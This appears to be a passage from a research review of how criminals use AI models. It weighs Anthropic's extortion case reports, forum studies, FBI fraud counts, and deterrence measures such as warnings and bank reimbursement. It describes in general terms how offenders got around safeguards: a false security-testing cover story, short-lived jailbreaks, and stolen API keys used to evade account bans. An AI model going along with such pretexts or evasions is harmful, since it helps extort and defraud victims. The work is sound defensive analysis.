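Anthropic concludes from the 2025 case that one operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team, although researchers dispute how much complete beginners gain. The manager who paid Conti's four researchers had a staff of 81, who were paid a total of $146,294 a month. But many of them wrote or maintained software used in numerous attacks, so they did much more than the lone offender needed. It would be fairer to compare the offender with one competent extortionist using ordinary hacking tools, but Anthropic doesn't estimate what such a person could do in a month.

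Much of the scale of the 2026 breach came from the choice of target, because breaking into one supplier let the affiliate reach 200 of its customers. A skilled person could probably have done the same without the agents, but would have had to learn how the supplier stored its customers' data and write programs to extract it. The agents did this work quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how long it would have taken without them, though it reports that another breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft.

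### How Anthropic chose its cases

Both accounts come from the company whose model the offenders used. According to the September report, its cases are the most notable and novel that Anthropic has found and "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence that agents can do this work, but a poor guide to how often criminals use them this way. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

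Anthropic can describe only the offenders it caught using Claude. Notable cases are also more likely to be successes, so readers learn little about offenders whose agents got stuck or took worthless data. The company may want its model to seem capable and its investigators vigilant, and it has little reason to dwell on how long an operation ran before anyone noticed. The ransom notes printed in the August report are simulations, so outsiders can't examine the real ones.

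Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines a wider sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample covers only some of its bans and leaves out everyone the company missed. In a longer version, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question some traditional assumptions about how to judge how dangerous an attacker is, including that technical sophistication is a good measure. A skilled break-in used to suggest a well-staffed group, but one person with an AI agent may now leave the same evidence.

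Despite these limits, the reports are useful to defenders. The September report includes technical traces that security teams can look for in their own systems. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it.

### When the model does the work

An agent carries out the work instead of just advising, so it can move directly from one stage to the next and shorten several stages at once. This can increase an offender's output far more than help with any single stage.

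Suppose one extortion takes 100 hours of work (the figures here are invented). The table compares a model that only writes the ransom note with an agent that does every step up to valuation ten times faster.

| Stages | No model | Model writes the note | Agent works up to valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, search and theft | 60 hours | 60 hours | 6 hours |
| Valuation | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Demand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
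| Negotiation, payment and laundering | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 99 | 28 |

The model that writes the note raises output by about 1 percent. The agent raises it to 3.6 times the old level, if there are enough suitable victims. With the agent, negotiating and handling the money take 68 percent of the offender's time, up from 19 percent. The offender would next want help with negotiation, and might run short of ways to launder the money.

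Faster sorting may also change which stolen documents offenders can use. If a theft yields 100,000 documents and a person needs 30 seconds for each, reading them all would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Few extortionists would have done this, but they could have searched for some obvious words and read a sample, so a model's help with valuing the data should be compared with that method. A model can read every document and may find a damaging record that a quick search would have missed.

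Personalised threats become easy to produce for the same reason. Meurs and colleagues treated a personalised note as a sign of extra effort, on the theory that offenders who put more work into a crime expect more money from it. That theory is less useful when a model can personalise every note in seconds. Small organisations may now receive the kind of detailed threat that offenders would once have reserved for rich victims.

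### Where a refusal could act

The ransom note is the easiest part for a model to refuse. It combines a threat with a demand for money, and hardly anyone except people who train staff to deal with extortion has a lawful reason to ask for one. But by then the offender already has the data, and can write a note by hand or adapt an old one. In the example above, an offender with an agent would lose one hour in 28 if the model refused to write the note.

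Refusing the earlier work would achieve much more, because without the agent the offender would need 100 hours again instead of 28, or something in between with a weaker substitute. However, the technical work closely resembles security testing, in which organisations pay specialists to try to break into their systems. The 2025 offender used this cover story with Claude, claiming to test networks under official support contracts. A model that rejected all such claims would obstruct real testers, much as the models Campbell and colleagues studied obstructed defenders.

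Valuation may be a better stage to watch. A security tester might copy a few records to prove that a thief could take them, but has no reason to work out how much the client would pay for silence or which of its donors would be easiest to blackmail. A request to summarise an organisation's finances looks like ordinary accounting unless the same account was used to take those records from somebody's network the day before. A system that tracks an account's activity over several days could detect this.

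Detection at this point comes too late to prevent the first theft, but it can protect later victims. Seventeen targets in a month is about one every two days. If the offender attacked them one at a time, a ban by Anthropic at the third might have spared up to 14 organisations, assuming no other model would have done the job nearly as well.

After the 2025 case, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and began developing a classifier, a program that recognises this type of activity. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude some months later, so the classifier and the company's other safeguards did not stop all extortionists from using it. These measures may have stopped others, but neither report measures this.

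Payment and laundering give investigators opportunities whether or not offenders use a language model. Two sources, a regulated currency exchange and a group of addresses without a known owner, accounted for more than 90 percent of the ransom payments that Gray and colleagues identified. Conti's members also sent much of their pay to exchanges that check customers' identities. An agent that speeds up a break-in doesn't remove the record of such payments. These figures are several years old, though, and offenders may have become more careful since.

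### Stolen keys and the limits of bans

Banning an offender's account works only if the offender depends on it. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys from several victims. An API key is a kind of password that lets a company's software use a model at the company's expense. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a non-profit they had already breached.

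According to Anthropic, criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power that somebody else pays for. The key also hides them, because their activity appears to come from its owner. Another offender in the September report automatically switched to victims' keys after stealing them. A third, a political activist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems and nobody broke into Anthropic's own systems.

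Attackers also stole an API key from METR, the evaluation organisation, and used up AI credits worth about $600,000 (The Hacker News, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*, 2026). In October, a breach at the coding service OpenCode may have exposed users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models (Poireault, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, 2026). A single theft of this kind could let an offender get around bans by all three companies.

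A developer can disable a stolen key, but this also cuts off the owner, whose products may depend on it. The owner can easily replace the key after noticing the theft. Spending limits and alerts about unusual use would probably help owners notice in less than three weeks. They would work less well for a large customer, because an attacker's requests could go unnoticed among millions of ordinary ones.

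An offender can use a stolen API key to get around an account ban, but the requests still go to the same model, which can refuse them, and the developer can still monitor their content. Refusals and content monitoring should therefore work better against offenders with stolen keys than checks on who opened the account.

Even a ban that works may only interrupt a group like this one. Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* describes how the collective has outlasted arrests, the closure of the forums it used and the conviction of its founders. Most ransomware groups don't last as long. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New AIC research examines the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups* puts their average lifespan at 1.36 years, based on 865 attacks between 2020 and 2022. But members may keep offending after a group's name disappears. Conti was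 probably a new name for an earlier group, Ryuk, and some of the money Ryuk had extorted helped to pay for it.

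## Underground forums and scam reports since 2022

Underground forums, where offenders swap advice, sell services and complain, provide evidence beyond the reports that AI companies publish. Researchers can read these forums without anyone's cooperation, and their findings since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are less dramatic than the company reports. Counts of scam reports come closer to measuring harm, but they rarely show whether the offender used a model.

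### Reading the forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They included a whole thread if even one post matched, so some of these threads have little to do with AI.

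Two of the researchers read about 3,200 threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. An open-weight model identified the rest as discussions of AI-assisted coding. These threads were longer and more detailed, but they would have been misleading on their own, because the random threads showed much more common uses unrelated to coding.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. Anyone can join these forums, so the study shows little about professional groups that talk in private, and it offers almost no direct evidence on fraud against companies.

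### Who uses models, and for what

Beginners mostly wanted a chatbot that would hack for them. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "Dark AI" services such as WormGPT as chatbots that would not refuse requests. Forum members often asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these services to build working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known services admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

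Forum members who could already program saved time. One had tried ten scripts for handling email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many of these successes came from members' legitimate jobs or hobbies, and the model usually replaced a web search or copied code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using a model to discover a new security flaw.

Language models were adopted most in businesses that already relied on automation and earned very little per item, such as spam websites, low-quality e-books and networks of fake social media accounts. Forum members still had to edit the text and manage the accounts, often for a few hundred dollars a week. The technology lowered costs for owners of spam websites, but it also reduced their income, because they said Google's AI summaries were taking away their visitors. Many responded by generating more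 pages.

Some romance fraudsters used models to talk to more people at once, while others used them to produce better replies, images and voice messages for fewer people. One said that answering with a cloned voice helped gain people's trust, while another thought that a difficult question would quickly expose an automated persona. Several believed that potential victims had become warier or had turned to companion chatbots, which made real human conversation more valuable. These accounts are more mixed than those of daily ChatGPT use in scam compounds, but offenders in both settings used models in similar ways to build trust.

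For payment and laundering, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents to move stolen money, and no market for such services.

A count from another forum supports this. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, assigned nine communities on Dread, a darknet forum, to six stages of fraud, then counted the posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 that contained AI-related terms.

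| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

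The last two stages have few mentions of AI partly because their communities are small. But if their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the middle three stages did, there would have been about 25 mentions instead of 8. Sundriyal and colleagues write that 86 percent of the mentions fall in the first three stages, though their own counts give 97 percent.

These figures measure talk about AI, and a comment on a news story counts as much as a report of a successful fraud. The six stages also leave out conversation with the victim, where a model could help an offender most. The low count for execution is therefore some evidence about fraud against banks, but not about romance scams.

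### Why beginners gain so little

Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was never the main obstacle for newcomers, because they can buy ready-made scripts or get older ones for free. The hard parts of a criminal business are mostly administrative, such as dealing with customers and getting the money out.

They also argue that newcomers learn through community. People join a forum to get answers, but also to meet others, build a reputation and feel like hackers. Much of the talk about Dark AI seemed to be part of this socializing, since members enjoyed speculating about the tools but did little with them. When forums filled up with chatbot-written posts, members objected that they had come for human interaction.

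If this is right, a model's advice adds little to what a beginner could learn from the best alternative, a forum. Forums offer free scripts, experienced members to question and perhaps a future accomplice. A chatbot may explain a technique more patiently, but it can't introduce the beginner to a money launderer.

However, forums are a poor place to test this theory. People who post there have chosen to learn with others, and someone who learned alone from a chatbot would have no reason to join. Members also complained that fewer people were visiting, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries. Another possible reason is that some would-be members now ask a chatbot instead.

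Hughes and colleagues reply that any really useful method would have produced a market in guides and tools, as earlier methods did. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, whose work they cite, also found little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots in 160 forum threads. This argument is persuasive for tools that many people can use at once, but weaker for a method that stops working when it becomes popular, because whoever discovers it has good reason to keep it secret.

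### Complaints about safeguards

Forum members' complaints are some of the best evidence on how offenders experience safeguards. Early on, members easily found ways to make mainstream chatbots answer forbidden requests. After late 2024, they complained that these methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many said the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than its American rivals.

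Some members turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, where a method that works once will keep working because the model never changes. But the answers were slower and generally much worse, and the models needed powerful hardware.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add useful friction even when offenders can get around them. A hobbyist can look for a new workaround each week, but someone who wants to build a business on a chatbot needs it to keep working. They compare this with police action against services that rent out cyberattacks. These services often return after police close them, but repeated disruption makes them harder to run and expand.

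AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. This is compatible with the forum members' complaints, because an expert in a test has to succeed only once. For offenders, how long a method lasts and how many people can use it matter more, and AISI's result doesn't cover either.

The complaints don't show how much crime the safeguards prevented. Nobody measured how long each method lasted, and members who had a reliable one may not have mentioned it. The safeguards also hinder only requests that a model would refuse, so they probably don't affect most of the coding help that members praised.

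Offenders who switch to an open-weight model probably give up less than they once did, because most of these complaints date from before 2026 and such models have improved since. Those who need help with messages rather than difficult code may lose little, since a small model stripped of its refusals gave the most usable answers in AISI's fraud test.

### The price of an illicit image

If safeguards force offenders to pay a specialist, changes in the specialist's price might show how well the safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues propose this measure for services that make fake nude images of real people. In an advertisement from the second quarter of 2023, a seller asked $1 for one image and $75 for 90, or about 83 cents each.

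The reasoning is that nobody would pay for something a free chatbot produced on request. When safeguards improve, sellers have to work harder, and the price should rise. Police and researchers can see advertised prices without buying anything, and they could track them for years. But the price has several parts:

price = computing + work to get around safeguards + compensation for legal risk + profit

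Only the second part of the price measures safeguards directly. Computing gets cheaper every year, so the price could fall even if safeguards stay just as strong. A new law might raise the price by making sellers more afraid of arrest. More competition would reduce sellers' profit, and a surge in demand would increase it. The price would also fall if open-weight models improved, even if every commercial chatbot still refused.

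Advertised prices are also hard to interpret. Some sellers may be scammers who never deliver, and regular customers may pay less than the advertised rate. Quality has changed so much since 2023 that a dollar now probably buys a more convincing image.

Researchers could control for some of these influences by also tracking the price of lawful image services. Cheaper computing should lower both prices, so a widening gap between them would be better evidence of stronger safeguards than the illicit price alone. Researchers could also look for sudden price changes when a developer alters its rules. In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok could make sexualised images of real people with few restrictions. If the measure works, illicit sellers' prices should have dropped around then. Hughes and colleagues do not report prices over time, so this remains untested.

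Even a good price measure would not capture everything safeguards do. A dollar is unlikely to deter someone who has already found a seller. Safeguards probably prevent more harm by stopping people who would misuse a free, familiar chatbot but would never look for an underground forum.

### What changed in 2026

Forum members widely adopted Claude for programming from January 2026, about the same time as legitimate programmers. Most of them used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Hughes and colleagues found that getting useful results still took considerable expertise, and beginners complained a lot. Members also increasingly complained about AI-built programs that became hard to maintain.

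Ways around safeguards became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that developers' defences were working fairly well. Members increasingly advertised and sought AI skills, and swindlers sold other members fake access to Claude. Some members discussed agents, but mainly for dull administrative tasks and running automated accounts.

Most forum members did not get richer when AI made programming easier. Members often announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software services fell, and some members did low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. This is what one would expect if programming was not the bottleneck, since writing software faster puts more of it on sale without adding buyers or victims.

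Hughes and colleagues think AI's effect on the job market may eventually matter more than the tools. If AI puts skilled programmers out of work, some may turn to crime, bringing expertise that most forum members lack.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which appears to contradict the finding that models do little for beginners. One of the company's main examples is a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organisations and people, mainly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data with Claude's help.

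This is impressive for one person, but Anthropic doesn't establish how much the activist already knew. In another case, a group used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in security products. Two members were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. These cases are good evidence that a few people can now do what used to take a large team, but much weaker evidence that someone with no relevant skills can.

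| | Hughes and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Members of open forums | Notable offenders caught using Claude, including state-linked groups |
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Evidence | What people wrote about their activities | What accounts did with the model |
| Likely omissions | Private groups and successes that people kept quiet | Users of other models, and ordinary or failed misuse |

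The dates explain part of the disagreement. Most of the threads that the forum researchers read closely were from before 2026, when models were much worse at working alone. But the two periods overlap by about seven months, and the forums were still full of complaints from beginners during those months.

The populations differ more, since someone who spends months on an espionage campaign has little in common with a forum member who wants to sell e-books. Hughes and colleagues ask whether AI has transformed a whole criminal economy, while Anthropic describes the most striking uses of its models. Both could be right if a few determined people gained a great deal and most others gained little.

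Neither source is neutral. Forum members boast, and they have reasons to hide their best methods. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major threat. Anthropic can see what an account did, though, and its two caveats bring its position closer to that of Hughes and colleagues. It notes that the attacks used familiar methods and that people still made the most important decisions, including whom to target and how to make money.

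Hughes and colleagues go too far when they say that, up to mid-2026, there is no empirical evidence of major disruption to hacking. Their data can support that conclusion only for open forums. Anthropic goes too far in the other direction if "sophisticated" refers to the attacker's skill rather than the size of the attacker's team. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what offenders could do before they used a model. Interviews with convicted offenders, checked against their chat histories, could show this.

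### Did scams increase after ChatGPT's release?

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change in the number of reports of malicious activity in two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. Their data covers January 2022 to October 2023 for AbuseIPDB and January 2021 to October 2023 for Chainabuse.

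Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it. In simplified form, the model is

reports = a + b × week + c × after + d × weeks since release + error

The variable "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the trend before the release, c is the jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

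| | Malicious addresses per week | Cryptocurrency scams per week |
|---|---|---|
| Level just before the release, on the fitted trend | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
| Jump at the release | 1.12 million (p < 0.001) | 722 (p < 0.001) |
| Jump as a share of that level | About 24% | About 76% |
| Change in the weekly trend | −16,670 (p = 0.079) | +10 (p = 0.044) |

Both databases show a large jump, but only cryptocurrency scams seemed to keep rising faster than before. Luu and Samuel then ran a second model that adjusted for Bitcoin's price and for similarity between consecutive weeks. The jump in cryptocurrency scams remained significant, though its plausible range was very wide, from 58 to 1,342 reports a week. The change in trend was no longer significant (p = 0.26), so there is little evidence that these scams kept rising faster than before.

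The cryptocurrency figures also don't match. The paper describes 281,115 scam reports, but the weekly numbers in the fitted model add up to only about 164,000. Luu and Samuel do not explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that the method attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which may have prompted more scams, more reports of old ones, or both. Controlling for Bitcoin's price would not remove that effect. Reports can also increase because more people hear about a database or connect their security software to it, even if crime stays the same.

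Luu and Samuel mention that a control series can strengthen this kind of study, but they don't use one. A control series is a count of something that the same outside events would affect but ChatGPT would not. If it jumped in the same week, ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation for the November jump. They also report no tests with false release dates. If the model found an equally large jump in, say, August 2022, the November jump would be much weaker evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

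The timing is also suspicious, because offenders would have needed time to try ChatGPT, work out what it was good for and change their methods. A gradual rise would be more plausible than an immediate jump of 24 or 76 percent. Sundriyal and colleagues found that Dread's banking community first mentioned AI 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and its laundering community after 27 months. The FBI's count of reported phishing showed no comparable jump in 2023.

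Luu and Samuel advise caution about inferring causes. Their results are consistent with ChatGPT having increased crime, but another cause could have produced much the same results. Their data ends in October 2023, so it can't show the effects of later models.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints, or 2.2 percent, referred to AI. These complaints accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3 percent.

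Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts these losses at $632 million, about 7 percent of all investment-scam losses. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-related email fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). A brochure from the complaint center, IC3, puts total losses from business email compromise, which includes CEO fraud, at $3 billion, so AI-related fraud accounted for about 1 percent of them.

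The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. Investment scams cause unusually large losses and make up most of the AI-related total, so the difference doesn't mean that AI doubled what offenders took.

The FBI acknowledges that the true figures may be higher. Victims may notice a strange video call but usually can't tell that a model wrote a message, so the count probably misses much of the use of language models in fraud. It could also include cases where the offender used no AI, such as when a fake investment company merely claimed to trade with AI.

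One year of figures isn't enough to tell whether AI-related fraud is increasing. Next year's total may rise simply because more victims think to mention AI. The FBI could make its count more useful by asking victims what they saw or heard, and by giving separate totals for synthetic voices and videos, suspected chatbot messages, and scams that only advertised AI.

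## Warnings, payment delays and scam detection outside the model

Nobody has measured how many crimes a model's refusals prevent, but there is better evidence about measures outside the model. Criminologists have shown warnings to people about to enter a dubious website, a pornography site has shown them to people searching for child sexual abuse material, and British banks have had to repay customers tricked by fraudsters. In all three cases, researchers could study what people did rather than ask them what they would do.

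### Warnings on a decoy website

Jeremy Prichard, a criminal lawyer at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues had a men's fitness website built, with ordinary articles on diet and muscle. Some of its advertisements were fake. Software randomly sent visitors who clicked one either straight to the entrance page of a supposed pornography site or first to a full-screen warning that they had to dismiss. The researchers recorded whether each visitor then clicked "enter". There was no site behind the page, so clicking produced only a maintenance notice.

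*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments. One advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse material, and the other advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

| Supposed site | What visitors saw first | Visitors | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" | No warning | 100 | 73% |
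| "Barely legal" | Police may trace users | 81 | About 50% |
| "Barely legal" | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| Picture uploads | No warning | 102 | 60% |
| Picture uploads | Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| Picture uploads | The same text, with a cartoon of an arrest | 249 | 38% |

The visitors did not know they were being studied, so they had no reason to behave better for the researchers. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime prevention programmes, gives the warnings its "Effective" rating based on these two experiments.

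The warnings mostly deterred less committed people. In the picture-upload experiment, 98 of the 177 people who saw the text warning clicked past it. Of those 98, 76 (78 percent) then tried to enter, compared with 64 percent of the people who reached the same page without a warning.

Some of the effect may come from the interruption itself. People in the control group had one page to click through and the others had two, and a few visitors leave at any extra page. This may not matter to a company that only wants fewer people to go ahead, but it makes the comparison with the control group little help in deciding what a warning should contain.

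In a later experiment, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) compared deterrent warnings with offers of help. Between 35 and 47 percent of people who saw a warning tried to enter the "barely legal" site, compared with about three quarters of those who saw none. Messages that pointed people towards therapy worked as well or nearly as well as a deterrent message, and adding a picture didn't help. The published odds ratios imply that about 73 of the 100 people in the control group tried to enter, the same number as in the earlier "barely legal" experiment. The two papers may therefore share a control group and so not be independent evidence.

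None of these experiments could track visitors after they left. A visitor who turned back might have gone to a real pornography site a minute later. The visitors were probably young Australian men who had clicked an advertisement out of curiosity, so the results are also a poor guide to how a determined offender would respond.

### reThink and the people who searched again

In February 2021 Pornhub began showing British users a warning when they searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added reThink, a simple chatbot with prewritten answers that directed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined how people used the site until August 2023.

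The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. Of the browsing sessions that set off a warning, 82 percent set off only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these sessions the "desist" group and take them as a sign that the warning worked. However, they did not compare these sessions with similar ones that had no warning, and the average session with one warning contained about 25 searches. Some people may have made a single stray search that they would never have repeated. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that others may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted and looked elsewhere.

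Slightly better evidence comes from a month when the chatbot was off. The table shows the share of all British searches on the site that triggered a warning.

| Month | What was running | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The share was lowest while the chatbot was running. But it was also 13 percent lower in July 2023 than in July 2021, and the chatbot wasn't running in either month, so something else was changing too. Pornhub had reworded the warning twice in the weeks before July 2023, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The data begins five months after the first warning appeared, so it cannot show how much the warning itself reduced searches.

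Very few people sought help, perhaps partly because chatbot use peaked at 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed. The chatbot led to 490 visits to the helpline's website, or one for about every 5,700 times it appeared. Staff traced 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, to the project. Engagement also fell over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

The warnings distressed some people who may not have been looking for abuse material, since some of the search terms were ambiguous. Several callers panicked because they thought the police would arrest them. In a small group of 5,637 sessions, users carried on despite repeated warnings. A developer would most want to stop these users, but the warnings seem to have had no effect on them.

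### Better wording on the dark web

A warning about police tracing is less believable on the Tor network, which hides its users' IP addresses. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM Intervention*, tested other messages on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor websites. Ahmia blocks searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and instead shows a page with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. For 70 days in late 2025, it rotated eight persuasive messages and a neutral one, and every tenth day it showed messages chosen at random.

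All eight persuasive messages drew more clicks on the link than the neutral one, and messages about harm to children drew the most. This comparison tests wording more fairly than the decoy websites do, because everyone saw a page of some kind.

The share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.73 percent in the 70 days before the campaign to 15.67 percent during it. This increase can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the new page also put the link to the programme first, whereas the old page listed a questionnaire above it. Ahmia's list of 1,281 banned terms also includes ordinary sexual words, on the grounds that people who use them there are often looking for abuse material. Some people who saw the warnings were therefore probably not looking for such material.

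*Preventive Pathways* (2026), a summary by Protect Children, the Finnish charity involved, reports that people clicked for help more than 380,000 times over the 140 days. That is far more than reThink achieved, though a click doesn't show that anyone finished the programme or stopped searching. In the charity's survey of more than 6,000 people who had looked for abuse material, three quarters of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. People who answer such a survey may be unusually willing to change.

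Google has also changed the warning it shows in several countries. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which fewer people triggered the new warning again in the same session, and helplines in five countries received more traffic. Like the other studies, it measured searching on one service.

There seems to be no comparable trial for grooming. For *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 men whom the authorities had caught sending sexual messages to children. Some had sent short greetings to many chat users and talked to whoever replied. Some said the conversations had not felt real. The researchers suggest that chat platforms use warnings and monitoring. A reminder that there is a real child at the other end seems worth testing. A platform could show it when an adult first writes to a child, before any sexual content,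 although many first messages are innocent.

### Making banks pay for fraud

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim personally instructs the bank to send money to the offender. The instruction is genuine, so asking for a password or a code sent to the victim's phone won't stop the payment. Banks can use several other measures to slow or interrupt it.

A bank can check that the payee's name matches the name on the receiving account. This can expose a supposed supplier whose account belongs to a money mule. It is less useful in a romance scam, where the victim may already expect to pay a stranger and the offender can explain away a mismatch. The bank can also show a warning that describes the likely scam, or hold the payment while someone phones the customer. A hold gives the victim time to talk to a friend, but it also delays people who are buying a car or paying a builder.

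Since October 2024, Britain has given payment firms a strong financial reason to use such measures. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that firms must reimburse eligible victims, and that the sending and receiving firms share the liability. Previously, a voluntary code covered reimbursement. Shared liability matters because fraud groups depend on mule accounts, which only the receiving firm can close.

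The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated the UK's policies on authorised push payment (APP) scams for the Payment Systems Regulator. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026) reports that losses have fallen by £73 million a year, that there have been about 35,000 fewer scams, and that firms with the worst records improved the most. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) concludes that the reimbursement rule was a significant reason why firms strengthened their controls, but not the only one. The headline figures cover the policies as a whole, so they don't show how much a name check, a warning or a payment hold achieves separately.

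Victims also get more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms reimbursed £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88 percent of the money lost in scams that the rules cover. The banking industry's figure for 2024 was 61 percent. Reimbursement helps victims a great deal, but it doesn't prevent crime, because the offender keeps the money unless a bank freezes it in time. The £73 million is therefore the better measure of the policy's effect on fraud.

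The evaluation found no significant sign that reimbursement makes customers careless or leads them to invent scams in order to claim, two effects that critics might expect. Firms rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had taken too little care, although that figure also depends on how strictly firms judge care.

### Where the fraud may have gone

The reimbursement rules cover payments within Britain, mainly by consumers. In *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator says the rules exclude international transfers and business transactions, and warns that criminals are adapting. An offender who persuades a victim to send money abroad therefore avoids the firms with the strongest reason to stop the payment.

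Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* concludes that the fall in fraud probably outweighed both the cost to firms and any shift to other channels. It describes that shift as possible but doesn't estimate its size. It puts the cost of all reported fraud in 2025 at £1.3 billion. The £73 million fall is less than 6 percent of that, so a modest increase elsewhere could hide it in the national total.

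Claims data might reveal displacement. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the 18 months to March 2026, and nearly a third were out of scope. Claims can fall outside the rules for many reasons, so the share alone doesn't prove displacement. If it kept growing because of international payments, that would be good evidence that offenders were changing routes.

The exclusions also mean that the rules do little about fraudsters who impersonate chief executives, because their victims are businesses and the money usually goes abroad. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to start a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the rules (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

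### Why a payment check works against any model

A bank can assess a payment by looking at the account, the amount, the customer's habits and whether other customers have reported the same payee. These checks don't depend on who or what wrote the messages that led to the payment, so they still apply if the offender switches from ChatGPT to an open-weight model, hires a translator or writes them by hand. To avoid the checks, the offender must find another way to receive money, which is usually harder than changing how the messages are written.

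Payment checks also become more useful as conversations take offenders less effort. In the earlier worked example, a group using a model could bring 200 victims a month to the point of payment but could handle only 100 payments. Closing a tenth of its mule accounts would prevent about ten frauds a month, however many victims it was talking to.

But payment comes near the end of the script. By then, a victim of romance baiting may have spent months attached to someone who doesn't exist, and a refund doesn't undo that. A hospital can't get stolen patient records back by withholding a ransom. Someone who grooms a child for sexual images usually doesn't want money. Prevention has to start earlier for these harms, and for fraud it would help if victims recognised the scam before reaching the bank.

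### Predicting what a caller will say next

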